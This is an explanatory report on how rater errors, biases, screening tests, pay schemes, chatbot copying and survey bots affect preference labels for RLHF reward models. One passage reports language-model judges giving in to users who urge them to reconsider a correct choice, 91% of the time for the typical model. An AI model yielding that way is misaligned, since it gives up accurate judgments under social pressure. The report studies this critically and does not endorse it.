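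More labels can make up for random error. Im and Li (2025) show in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that when good and bad answers are hard to tell apart, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. That factor is about 2.8 at 20% errors and 25 at 40%.

### When the wrong labels share a habit

Now let the better answer be the shorter one, and let careful raters choose it 65% of the time. The other 30% of the workforce might check as carefully as everybody else, guess, or always pick the longer answer. (Earlier sections described how often raters lean towards length and confidence.)

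To see what happens next, it helps to follow the margin into the language model. Shapira and colleagues and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* both use a standard result for the ideal outcome of RLHF:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(margin / λ)

The odds compare how likely the language model is to write one answer rather than the other, and λ is the strength of the penalty for differing from the original model. The last column of the table assumes that the original model wrote both answers equally often and uses 0.1 as an example value of λ.

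| What the 30% do | Votes for the better answer | Reward margin | Better answer's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check carefully | 65.0% | 0.62 | 99.8% |
| Guess | 60.5% | 0.43 | 98.6% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 45.5% | −0.18 | 14.1% |

Guessing by raters barely reduces the final probability of the better answer, because strong optimisation turns even a modest lead into near-certainty. If the worse answer has a modest lead, strong optimisation makes that answer nearly certain instead.

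The usual measures of label quality can miss the difference completely. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in half of all pairs. The raters who always pick the longer answer then raise the better answer's share of the vote to 75.5% in those pairs and lower it to 45.5% in the others. The average is 60.5%, the same as with the guessers. A company that checked only the overall share of correct labels would rate the two workforces equally, although one of them is training the reward model to reward length more than quality.

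A habit shared by fewer than 30% of raters can reverse the result. If careful raters prefer the shorter answer 65 to 35, the longer answer wins once 23% of all raters always choose it. If 90% of careful raters preferred the shorter answer, it would take 44% to reverse the result. Shared habits therefore do the most harm where careful raters are already divided, or where many of them also miss the fault.

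A small bias can matter if it recurs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* works through a case in which 20% of judgments come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain style. This moves the overall vote from 50% to 53% and the margin by 0.12. With λ at 0.1, that would more than triple the odds of the favoured style.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't help. The paper gives the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, but the 3-point shift is the same with or without the correlation. All these inputs are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

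### Raters who explained a choice they hadn't made

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their preferences by secretly swapping their choices. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of two faces, were handed the one they had rejected, and explained why they liked it. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and asked each to choose between the answers in 20 pairs from Anthropic's data. After half of the choices, Wu showed the chosen answer by itself on a new page and asked for reasons. On four of those pages per person, Wu instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice. Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped pages, or 9%.

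In another 69 cases, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice. In 42, the reasons fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 they were too vague to fit either. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Venus came to be linked with the name Lucifer. The swapped answer just called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The website recorded each choice before swapping it, so a reward model trained on those records would have received what people actually chose, and this result isn't evidence of wrong labels. Wu argues that participants who notice a swap and keep quiet would corrupt the training data just like those who don't notice. But the swap changed neither group's recorded labels, and ordinary labelling sites don't swap answers. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 91% as the error rate e in the formula.

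The experiment suggests that people remember these choices poorly or aren't very committed to them, but some participants may have noticed a swap without objecting. They were asked for reasons, not whether the page was showing the right answer, and some may have assumed that they had clicked the wrong button. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The published confidence interval for missed swaps, 86% to 94%, also treats all 200 trials as independent, although 39 people missed all four of their swaps and the other 11 made all the objections.

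A small change would make the design more relevant to reward models: researchers could show both answers again after the swap and let people choose a second time. If many people chose the answer they had originally rejected, the second label really would be a result of the swap. This could well happen, since Wu cites a study in which swapping people's choices between faces carried over into their later choices.

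When companies make raters justify their choices, a fluent reason is weak evidence that the rater compared the answers. In about a fifth of the experiment's swapped trials, people gave a fluent reason for the answer they had rejected.

Participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time, a less prominent finding but a more worrying one for label quality. If those labels are right 75% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the participants were right about 62% of the time. Wu didn't measure their thinking style or check the answers for factual errors, so we can't tell whether more reflective people did better or noticed more swaps.

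Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models acting as judges. When told calmly that they had preferred the other answer, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When a user correctly named their choice but urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. According to the abstract, acceptance of a false attribution exceeds 50% when the judge's earlier reasoning is missing, but that figure comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1, and only four of the fifteen became significantly more accepting in that condition. The models are also old for late 2026, and the objection about timing applies here too, since people don't normally argue with an AI judge after it has entered a label.

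### Flipping labels on purpose

To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's data, flipped the labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them at random, and trained reward models on the results. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about two billion. Both are much smaller than the reward models that companies use.

The average margin on 8,552 test pairs halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the human-preferred answer scored higher. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. Wu concludes that standard evaluation can fail to detect that a reward model has been badly weakened.

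Random errors in preference labels push a reward model's scores closer together. The smaller margin is not harmful in itself, since multiplying all the scores by two would widen it without changing which answer comes first. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to get the order right. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a language model learns slowly when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all of its answers, however accurate their order. Developers can undo some of the narrowing by rescaling the scores.

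Accuracy fell more than it appears to. DeBERTa lost 17.4 points when half the labels were flipped, which brought it down to chance (50%), so it must have started at about 67%. Only those 17 points above chance were useful, and flipping 30% of the labels removed about a quarter of them.

The test labels are unreliable as well. If a quarter of them are wrong at random, the measured accuracy is 0.25 + 0.5a, where a is the true accuracy. A measured fall of 4.5 points would then mean a fall of 9 points in true accuracy.

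Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in Anthropic's data were already wrong, based on the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. This looks too low. If the two groups were equally accurate, each was wrong 25% of the time. For the crowdworkers to have been wrong only 10% to 15% of the time, the researchers must have been much less accurate than they were. Im and Li cite an estimate of 25% to 30%. If 25% of the labels were already wrong, Wu's two halving points correspond to total error rates of roughly 33% and 41%.

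The halving points are rough, because Wu read them off a fitted curve and trained no Gemma model between 30% and 50% flips. By the formula for random error, 25% flips should halve the margin of a close pair, and fewer should halve that of a clear pair. Gemma's halving point of 32.6% is higher, so the model evidently wasn't fitting the vote shares exactly.

Some of the other results fit the arithmetic well. As flips increased, DeBERTa's confident correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none, but confident wrong ones didn't become more common. The scores shrank towards zero instead of reversing. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% flips. So even errors that favour no kind of answer can make a reward model rely more on a superficial cue, perhaps because they weaken the real signal relative to that cue.

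### Picking the best of 64 answers

Wu also tested whether weakened reward models choose worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. The reward model trained on unflipped labels then graded the picks. With no flips, picking the top answer of 64 raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as flips increased, and there was no gain when 50% of labels were flipped.

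The result at 50% was inevitable, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. Wu also points out that every reward model, even that one, gave its top answer a higher score when there were more answers to choose from, and calls this an illusion of optimisation. But random scores would show the same rise, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of two.

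A bigger limitation is that the clean reward model served as the standard. It was trained on labels from the same crowdworkers, including any who preferred answers with dead links, so a high grade means only that an answer scores well with a model trained on those labels. The gain of 0.335 is also inflated, because the clean model graded answers it had picked itself. The test can measure the effect of extra random flips, but it can't detect a systematic error already in the original data.

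### Are mistakes on close pairs worse?

Raters make more mistakes on close pairs, so it matters how much those mistakes harm the reward model. Wu compared flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins and on the 30% with the largest. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal. DeBERTa then disagreed with the version trained on clean labels for 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after flipping the clearest pairs and 20% after flipping 30% at random.

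This is the opposite of what one would expect. If careful raters choose the better answer 55% of the time in the closest 30% of pairs, 70% in the middle 40% and 90% in the clearest 30%, then 71.5% of all labels favour the better answer. Flipping the labels on the closest pairs lowers that to 68.5%, while flipping them on the clearest pairs lowers it to 47.5%, so that most labels favour the worse answer.

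Wu doesn't say how the pairs were ranked. The results would make sense if the ranking was accidentally reversed, but that is only a guess. Another possibility is that close pairs teach a reward model finer distinctions that clear pairs don't cover. Until somebody repeats the experiment and reports how the pairs were ranked, the experiment is weak support for the claim that errors on close pairs are especially damaging.

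An earlier paper, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), found no such effect. It compared uniformly random flips with two kinds of error that fall mostly on close pairs, and all three did similar harm at the same overall error rate. The two studies aren't exactly comparable, because Gao and colleagues' errors made the labels on close pairs more random, whereas Wu reversed every one of them.

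Average harm may be the wrong thing to measure. A true answer and a fluent false one can look about equally good to most raters. Mislabeling such pairs might hardly affect accuracy on a test set of mostly ordinary chat, but it could determine whether the reward model scores a false dose above the correct one.

### Why estimates of tolerance differ

Studies differ widely on how many wrong labels a model can tolerate. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) report in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that reward models are unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. They trained four models on each of four datasets, and with 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

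Those percentages overstate how well the models did, because random guessing would also retain much of the best accuracy. If the best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it means being right 55% of the time, so the advantage over chance falls from 20 points to 5. The lowest figure came from Anthropic's data, which probably had the most errors to begin with. Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities clustered around 50% as more labels were flipped, much as the formula implies. On one dataset this improved calibration, presumably because the model had been overconfident.

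Corrupting labels can also mean replacing them with random ones instead of flipping them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on seven-level ratings did as well as ever with 25% of its labels replaced at random, and still learned something useful at 50%. But a random rating on that scale favours the wrong answer only three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of them. The same model was also barely affected by what the paper calls systematic noise, which moved ratings by one level. An error like that changes how strong a preference looks but doesn't favour long or confident answers, so we can learn little from this result about raters' shortcuts.

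In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), about a third of 300,000 simulated labels differed from the error-free ones. The reward model trained on these labels followed much the same trend as with perfect labels, but the researchers suspect that it needs more comparisons before the trend becomes clear.

Im and Li's experiments suggest that the material and the model matter as much as the error rate. They measured how far apart a language model's internal representations placed two kinds of statement about an AI system's attitudes. When the two kinds were far apart, accuracy held up until a large share of labels was wrong, but when they were close, it soon began to fall almost in a straight line. Wrong labels affected a model with eight billion parameters less than one with three billion, and affected a version of the larger model already trained to follow instructions least.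 This may be why Gemma withstood more flipped labels than DeBERTa did. The results also suggest that random errors about subtle facts will be harder to average away than random errors about tone.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on how the reward model is trained. Sun and colleagues simulated raters who were wrong 5% to 38% of the time, mostly on close pairs. They compared Bradley-Terry reward models with simple classifiers, which learn to label each answer as a winner or a loser without comparing it to the other answer in the pair. The Bradley-Terry models picked better answers when the error rate was below about 10%, but the classifiers did better when it was higher.

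The error rate depends on the answers as well as the raters. In the paper's model, the same raters label 67% of pairs correctly when the answers to a prompt are similar in quality and 84% when quality varies about three times as much. Showing raters answers that differ more in quality could therefore improve the labels without changing the raters.

### When there is no separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Gao and colleagues measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which a much larger reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the original model's. Raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the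 labels were wrong.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports worse results. In its experiments, the chance of a flip depended on features of the pair, such as the average length of the two answers and the difference between them. Wrong labels were therefore more common in certain kinds of pairs, but the design did not make them consistently favour the longer answer. The table shows how a DPO-trained model with one billion parameters performed on two datasets. Accuracy is the share of test pairs it ordered correctly, and another language model judged the win rate.

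| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate | HH_Golden, accuracy | HH_Golden, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 84% | 30% |
| 30% | 55% | 65% | 73% | 21% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 27% |

On HH_Golden, where the good and bad answers are very different, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only five points but made the model's writing worse than before training. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell almost to chance, while the win rate ended close to where it started. Accuracy can therefore mislead about answer quality in either direction, which is a stronger reason to be cautious about it than the stable accuracy in Wu's experiment.

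Part of the collapse on HH_Golden is due to DPO, not just the labels. With the same 10% of flips, the paper's own method, which uses features of each pair to estimate the chance that its label is wrong, had a win rate of 89%. But the simulated mistakes depended on the kind of features the method uses, so real raters' mistakes may be harder to correct.

None of these training experiments simulated some raters always choosing the longer or more confident answer, the habit that reverses the order in the arithmetic. Researchers could easily add this by taking pairs with known errors, giving a growing share of the votes to the longer answer, and comparing the resulting reward model with one trained on the same number of random mistakes.

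Knowing that raters favour longer answers wouldn't be enough to correct the problem, though. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier attempts to weaken the link between length and reward by balancing the lengths in the training data or scoring length separately. Both methods weakened the link, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer, in some cases presumably because they wanted the detail.

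## Screening tests, attention checks and gold questions

Correcting a reward model for its raters' habits is hard, so a company may do better to hire raters who don't have those habits. It can test applicants, mix checks into the work and tie pay to the results. But a test only screens out raters who make the kind of mistake it measures, and most published tests measure attention or agreement rather than the ability to catch a plausible error.

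### Two hiring policies from 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by overall quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for writing, but made the final choice by judgment.

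Anthropic's policy was much looser. Bai and colleagues invited American workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, judged the busiest ones mainly by their writing, and banned only a few for very poor work. They never filtered workers by agreement. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking. When they tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers, data quality seemed considerably lower, though they only spot-checked it.

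OpenAI's tests didn't obviously make raters agree with each other more, since a separate group that OpenAI hired without testing agreed slightly more often. But the team mainly wanted people who would notice sensitive content.

The InstructGPT team also split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. The gap is small, so replacing some of these raters with others would have made fairly little difference, at least on ordinary prompts.

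A 75% cutoff is stricter than it sounds. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If a candidate and a researcher are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree 74.5% of the time, just below the cutoff.

Agreement with researchers is the right test for only some of the roles Coyne describes. It suits raters who are meant to apply the designers' preferences, but if raters represent the public, it will remove the people whose disagreement the company wants to record. For factual questions, a researcher's label is a good standard only if the researcher has checked the facts.

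None of OpenAI's tests specifically measured whether candidates caught factual errors. OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they labelled the training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluations. Neither company tested thinking style, but raters' traits barely predicted their inconsistency in PluriHarms, so testing candidates on a sample of the actual work may be more useful than a thinking-style test.

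### What the checks can catch

A company can keep testing raters after they start work, using attention checks and gold questions. An attention check is an item that anybody who reads it should get right. A gold question looks like any other item, but the company already knows the correct label.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the checks behind the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people compared answers. In one attention check, the prompt asks for an essay for a school science project. One of the four answers is an essay, and the others are a recipe, a joke and text about booking a cruise. The correct choice here doesn't depend on the rater's taste. Gold questions about which of several reasonable answers is best would have made little sense, because the dataset was meant to capture personal opinions.

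Raters first did ten training tasks, and 9.4% of training tasks were attention checks. The team removed anyone who failed two checks. It also held back each group of 500 raters until the group had passed at least 85% of its checks.

These rules are more lenient than they look. A rater who did only the ten required tasks would see about one check on average, so they would have little chance to fail twice. If a fifth of a group chose at random and everyone else always passed, the group would still reach 85%, because a guesser picks the essay a quarter of the time.

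As another safeguard, the team had raters explain every choice in writing during training and 28% of their choices afterwards, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations. Over the whole project, the team removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. These removals probably caught many who weren't trying, although Wu's swapped answers showed that people can write a fluent reason for a choice they never made.

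A rater can pass the essay check by reading one line of each answer, then choose by length or tone for the rest of the day. Gold questions can catch this habit only if it leads to the wrong answer. If the longer answer is correct in eight of ten test pairs, someone who always picks the longer one will score 8 without reading either answer. The same person will score 5 if the longer answer is correct in only five pairs.

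*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which had people judge how harmful AI-generated images were, warns that attention and consistency checks may also miss raters who nearly always answer "not harmful". The team flagged anyone who gave that answer more than 35 times, then inspected suspicious work by hand. Manual inspection is sensible here because some people may honestly find most of the images harmless.

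*PhyGround* (2026), a project in which people rated AI-generated videos, removed raters only when they showed several warning signs at once, such as giving a video the same score for every quality and differing sharply from other raters. Disagreement alone wasn't enough, because an honest rater can be unusually strict or lenient. The project still removed 107 of its 459 raters.

Checks also take up paid time. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), which had people label the emotions in images, added dummy questions to 20% of the items and questions about whether some object was in the picture to another 20%. That is manageable when a check takes a few seconds, but a good gold question for a preference comparison takes as long to answer as a real comparison, and somebody has to establish the right answer first.

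### Setting a pass mark

Any pass mark will admit some bad raters and turn away some good ones. The table shows the chance of passing for three kinds of rater when every gold question has two options.

| Pass mark | Guesser | Right 75% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 out of 10 | 17% | 78% | 99% |
| 8 out of 10 | 5% | 53% | 93% |
| 9 out of 10 | 1% | 24% | 74% |
| 14 out of 20 | 6% | 79% | over 99% |

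A pass mark of 8 out of 10 keeps out nearly all guessers, but it also rejects almost half of the raters who are right 75% of the time, which is about how accurate Anthropic's crowdworkers may have been. Doubling the length of the test helps more than changing the pass mark. A pass mark of 14 out of 20 lets in about as many guessers but rejects far fewer of these more accurate raters.

Suppose that of 100 applicants, 20 guess, 60 are right 75% of the time and 20 are right 90% of the time. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, about 1 of the guessers, 32 of the middle group and 19 of the most accurate group will pass. Average accuracy rises from 73% to 80%, but the company loses about half its applicants. It could instead keep more of them and give less weight to labels from the weaker ones.

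*A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) set a pass mark of 7 out of 10 for people who would judge videos about research papers. The researchers chose this mark to be strict while still keeping enough raters. Candidates answered questions about background knowledge in their own words, so guessing would have helped them much less than on a test with two options per question.

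Collecting more votes on each comparison is an alternative to a stricter test. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single raters agreed with OpenAI's researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters agreed 77% of the time. If raters and researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the majority would agree 78% of the time, so the extra votes helped about as much as one could hope. But three votes cost three times as much as one, and extra votes reduce only random error.

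Companies can also inspect finished work, but small samples are unreliable. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), researchers checked at least 10% of the labels in each batch and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. They considered full agreement unrealistic and too expensive, and worried that demanding it would introduce their own biases into the labels.

A 10% check of a 500-label batch covers 50 labels and allows five disagreements. A batch would still pass 22% of the time if the researchers would dispute 15% of its labels. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), another project on judging videos, inspected 20% of each batch and gave the whole batch to a different rater if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong. Before they started, its raters also did 30 practice items and went over their mistakes, which can correct misunderstandings in people whom a pass mark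 would just exclude.

A public leaderboard that lets anyone vote has no hiring test, and careless votes matter most when two models are nearly tied. Under the Elo formula that Bai and colleagues give, a model with a 10-point lead over another wins 51.4% of the votes between them. Visitors who guess can, on average, only shrink that lead. But if just 3% of visitors always picked the lower-ranked model, perhaps because it writes longer answers, the two would be about level.

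### Paying for effort the company can't see

Pay might make raters careful, but the company has to pay for something it can measure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat this as a problem of hidden effort. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest, and only the rater knows η.

The usual method is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons and count how often the two agree:

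agreement = (1 + cη) / 2

c is larger when the comparisons are clear-cut and the expert shares the rater's preferences. Suppose a careful rater and an expert each independently have a 75% chance of choosing the same one of the two answers. Then c is 0.25, and a perfectly careful rater will agree with the expert 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who chooses without reading the answers.

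Liu and colleagues propose repeating some items instead, as Ghafouri and colleagues do, and counting how often raters make the same choice:

agreement = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

The parameter δ (delta) accounts for careful raters who change their minds. It is the share of carefully judged items on which their repeat choice is effectively random, so they contradict their first choice on half of those items.

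The table compares a rater who is always careful with one who is careful 80% of the time. The last column is a rough calculation of how many checks a company needs to tell them apart if it accepts a 5% risk of each kind of mistake.

| Method | Agreement, always careful | Agreement, careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, c = 0.25 | 62.5% | 60% | about 4,100 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | about 110 |
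| Repeats, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64.4% | about 1,900 |

Liu and colleagues also calculated a best case in which the expert knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer. On three of four real datasets, checking a rater still took about 100 to 500 items. They point out that if a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a company that can afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling. On the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, far fewer items were enough.

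The advantage of repeats depends on δ being small. Liu and colleagues consider a small δ natural and use 0.02 in their main simulations of pay. But the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices after three days. If they were all being careful, δ was 0.64, as in the last row, and most of the advantage disappears. Repeating items sooner would lower δ, but some raters would then remember their earlier choices.

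Asking raters the same question twice tests their consistency, but it misses systematic errors. A rater who always picks the longer answer will count as perfectly careful. Comparing the rater's choices with those of experts might expose the habit.

Next, the company has to turn the results into pay. Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts. Under a bonus contract, the rater gets a base salary plus a fixed bonus for passing a set number of the n checks. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. The researchers measure each contract's shortfall, which is how much worse off the company is than if it could observe effort directly:

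bonus shortfall ∝ 1 / √(n log n)

linear shortfall ∝ 1 / n

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 would cut the linear contract's shortfall to 25% of its original size, but the bonus contract's only to about 44%. They also prove that no contract, however complicated, can shrink the shortfall faster than 1/n. These rates apply as n gets large, so they don't guarantee that linear pay is better with only a few checks.

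The shortfall exists because a careful rater can be unlucky. People who dislike risk want extra money for accepting pay that depends partly on chance, and more checks reduce the role of chance. For a rater who doesn't mind risk, linear pay has no shortfall with any number of checks. Another drawback of a bonus is that it motivates raters mainly near the threshold, because a rater comfortably above it gains almost nothing by reading the next comparison more carefully.

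If raters could choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, such as careful and careless, the bonus would do much better, with a shortfall that shrinks exponentially. Liu and colleagues instead make the reasonable assumption that people can be a little more or less careful.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, and the researchers didn't test the contracts on real raters. When Beck and colleagues offered people a bonus for accuracy, it had no consistent effect. A contract based on repeated items could backfire, because a rater who always picks the longer answer would earn full pay for no effort, and others might copy them.

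### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who wants to save effort can now paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice within seconds instead of guessing.

Most evidence about crowdworkers using language models comes from writing tasks. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers from language models. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 people. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

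The same paper cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a more recent pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have done so for reasons unrelated to language models.

Even raters who use AI only as a second opinion may repeat its answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave some of its 410 crowdworkers a language model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and their labels moved towards the model's.

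Gold questions don't catch raters who copy from a chatbot, because the chatbot may well answer them correctly. One that is right 95% of the time would pass the 8-out-of-10 test 99% of the time, so the test would select people who copy from it. On factual questions, the copied labels might even be better than the raters' own. But 100 raters who copy the same model provide only one opinion, and the company will mistake their agreement for confirmation. The labels are also useless for learning what people prefer.

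Tools that detect AI-written text don't help when a rater only clicks on an answer. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) looks for agreement between workers that a language model's labels can't explain. The model first labels the items. Among the items where it chose A, workers who copied it will also have chosen A. If two workers both tend to choose B on the same few items, they probably noticed something for themselves. The method doesn't require known correct answers, but two workers who share a shortcut could also agree in this way.

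### Bots that pass attention checks

Software can also do the whole job without a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a survey-taking program on OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program answers as a fictional person with a set age, education and income, keeps a record of its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks.

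It also filled in the need for cognition scale, with an internal consistency of 0.99. That is suspiciously high, since people usually score between 0.80 and 0.90, but a company would be unlikely to notice it in one applicant. A company that screened raters by questionnaire could therefore end up measuring the thinking style of an invented person.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests worked well, but a standard attention check did not. The best test looked for inhuman typing, such as an unusually fast or even rhythm. Others used questions that are too hard for most people, or instructions in transparent text that only software would read.

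Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five tests, while every commercial agent given a simple prompt failed at least one. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk supplied most of Anthropic's data in 2022. Some of the people who failed may have pasted in text or looked up answers. The tests may also miss people who use a chatbot for only some of their answers, so Prolific's 6% doesn't conflict with the 45% who tried to copy or paste.

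Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's paper and its follow-ups overstate the threat from bots and mix up different risks, though one of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry of people who fill in surveys for money, and evidence that some apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English. A random label has the same effect on a reward model whether it came from a person or a program.

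Preference comparison may be more exposed to bots than surveys are, because typing is the best way to detect a bot and a rater who only clicks doesn't type. It may also pay enough to make bots profitable. One expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that the researchers never caught. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so running it would lose money. But Community Alignment's raters earned at least $28 an hour, or $10.50 for 22.5 minutes, which is more than the agent cost.

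## Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A pass mark either keeps or rejects each rater. A company could instead keep most of its raters and weight each one by estimated reliability, so that careful people's labels count for more in training. It would have to know who is careful, and gold questions are an expensive way to find out. Since the 1970s, statisticians have been able to estimate people's accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers, but their method assumes that people's mistakes are independent.

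### Scoring raters without an answer key

The method was first meant for medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate when nobody knows the patient's true answer. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos in which several people judged how bored or engaged someone looked, sets out the procedure in four steps:

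1. Use everybody's labels to guess the correct label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with those guesses to estimate the rater's error rate.
3. Guess the correct labels again, now giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The pattern of agreement between raters contains information about their accuracy, even when the correct answers are unknown. Suppose three people judge thousands of comparisons and make independent mistakes. One is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. The accurate rater will agree with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while the other two will agree with each other on 52%. Only two sets of accuracies fit those figures: 90%, 60% and 60%, or the mirror image, 10%, 40% and 40%. Starting from a majority vote leads the procedure to the first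 set, because it amounts to assuming that most raters do better than chance.

A rater with accuracy p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), the log odds of being right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If one 90% rater prefers answer A and two 60% raters prefer B, the total in favour of A is 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41, or about 1.4. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.80 that A is better, although the majority chose B.

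The procedure converges slowly, and Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure" in their abstract. The raters look fairly similar at first, because the accurate rater agrees with the majority vote on 82% of pairs and the others on 76%. When the accurate rater disagrees with all the others, the first re-estimate gives that rater's choice only a 31% chance of being right. This figure passes 50% in the sixth round and then rises gradually to 80%. In this example, the final labels always match the accurate rater's choices, which raises their accuracy from 79% to 90%.

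The full version estimates a separate error rate for each true answer. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistics program Stan, compares raters to medical tests. Mammograms catch most breast cancers but raise many false alarms, while biopsies miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference.

The extra detail can matter a lot. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), simulated raters cast three, five or seven votes on each product. The full method recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. A simpler rule with one weight per rater barely beat the majority vote, and with three votes the two gave identical results.

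Preference comparisons would probably benefit less from separate error rates for each true label. The only possible labels are that the first answer is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. Separate error rates for these can reveal a habit of picking the first answer or declaring ties, but not a habit of picking the longer answer, since it sometimes comes first and sometimes second.

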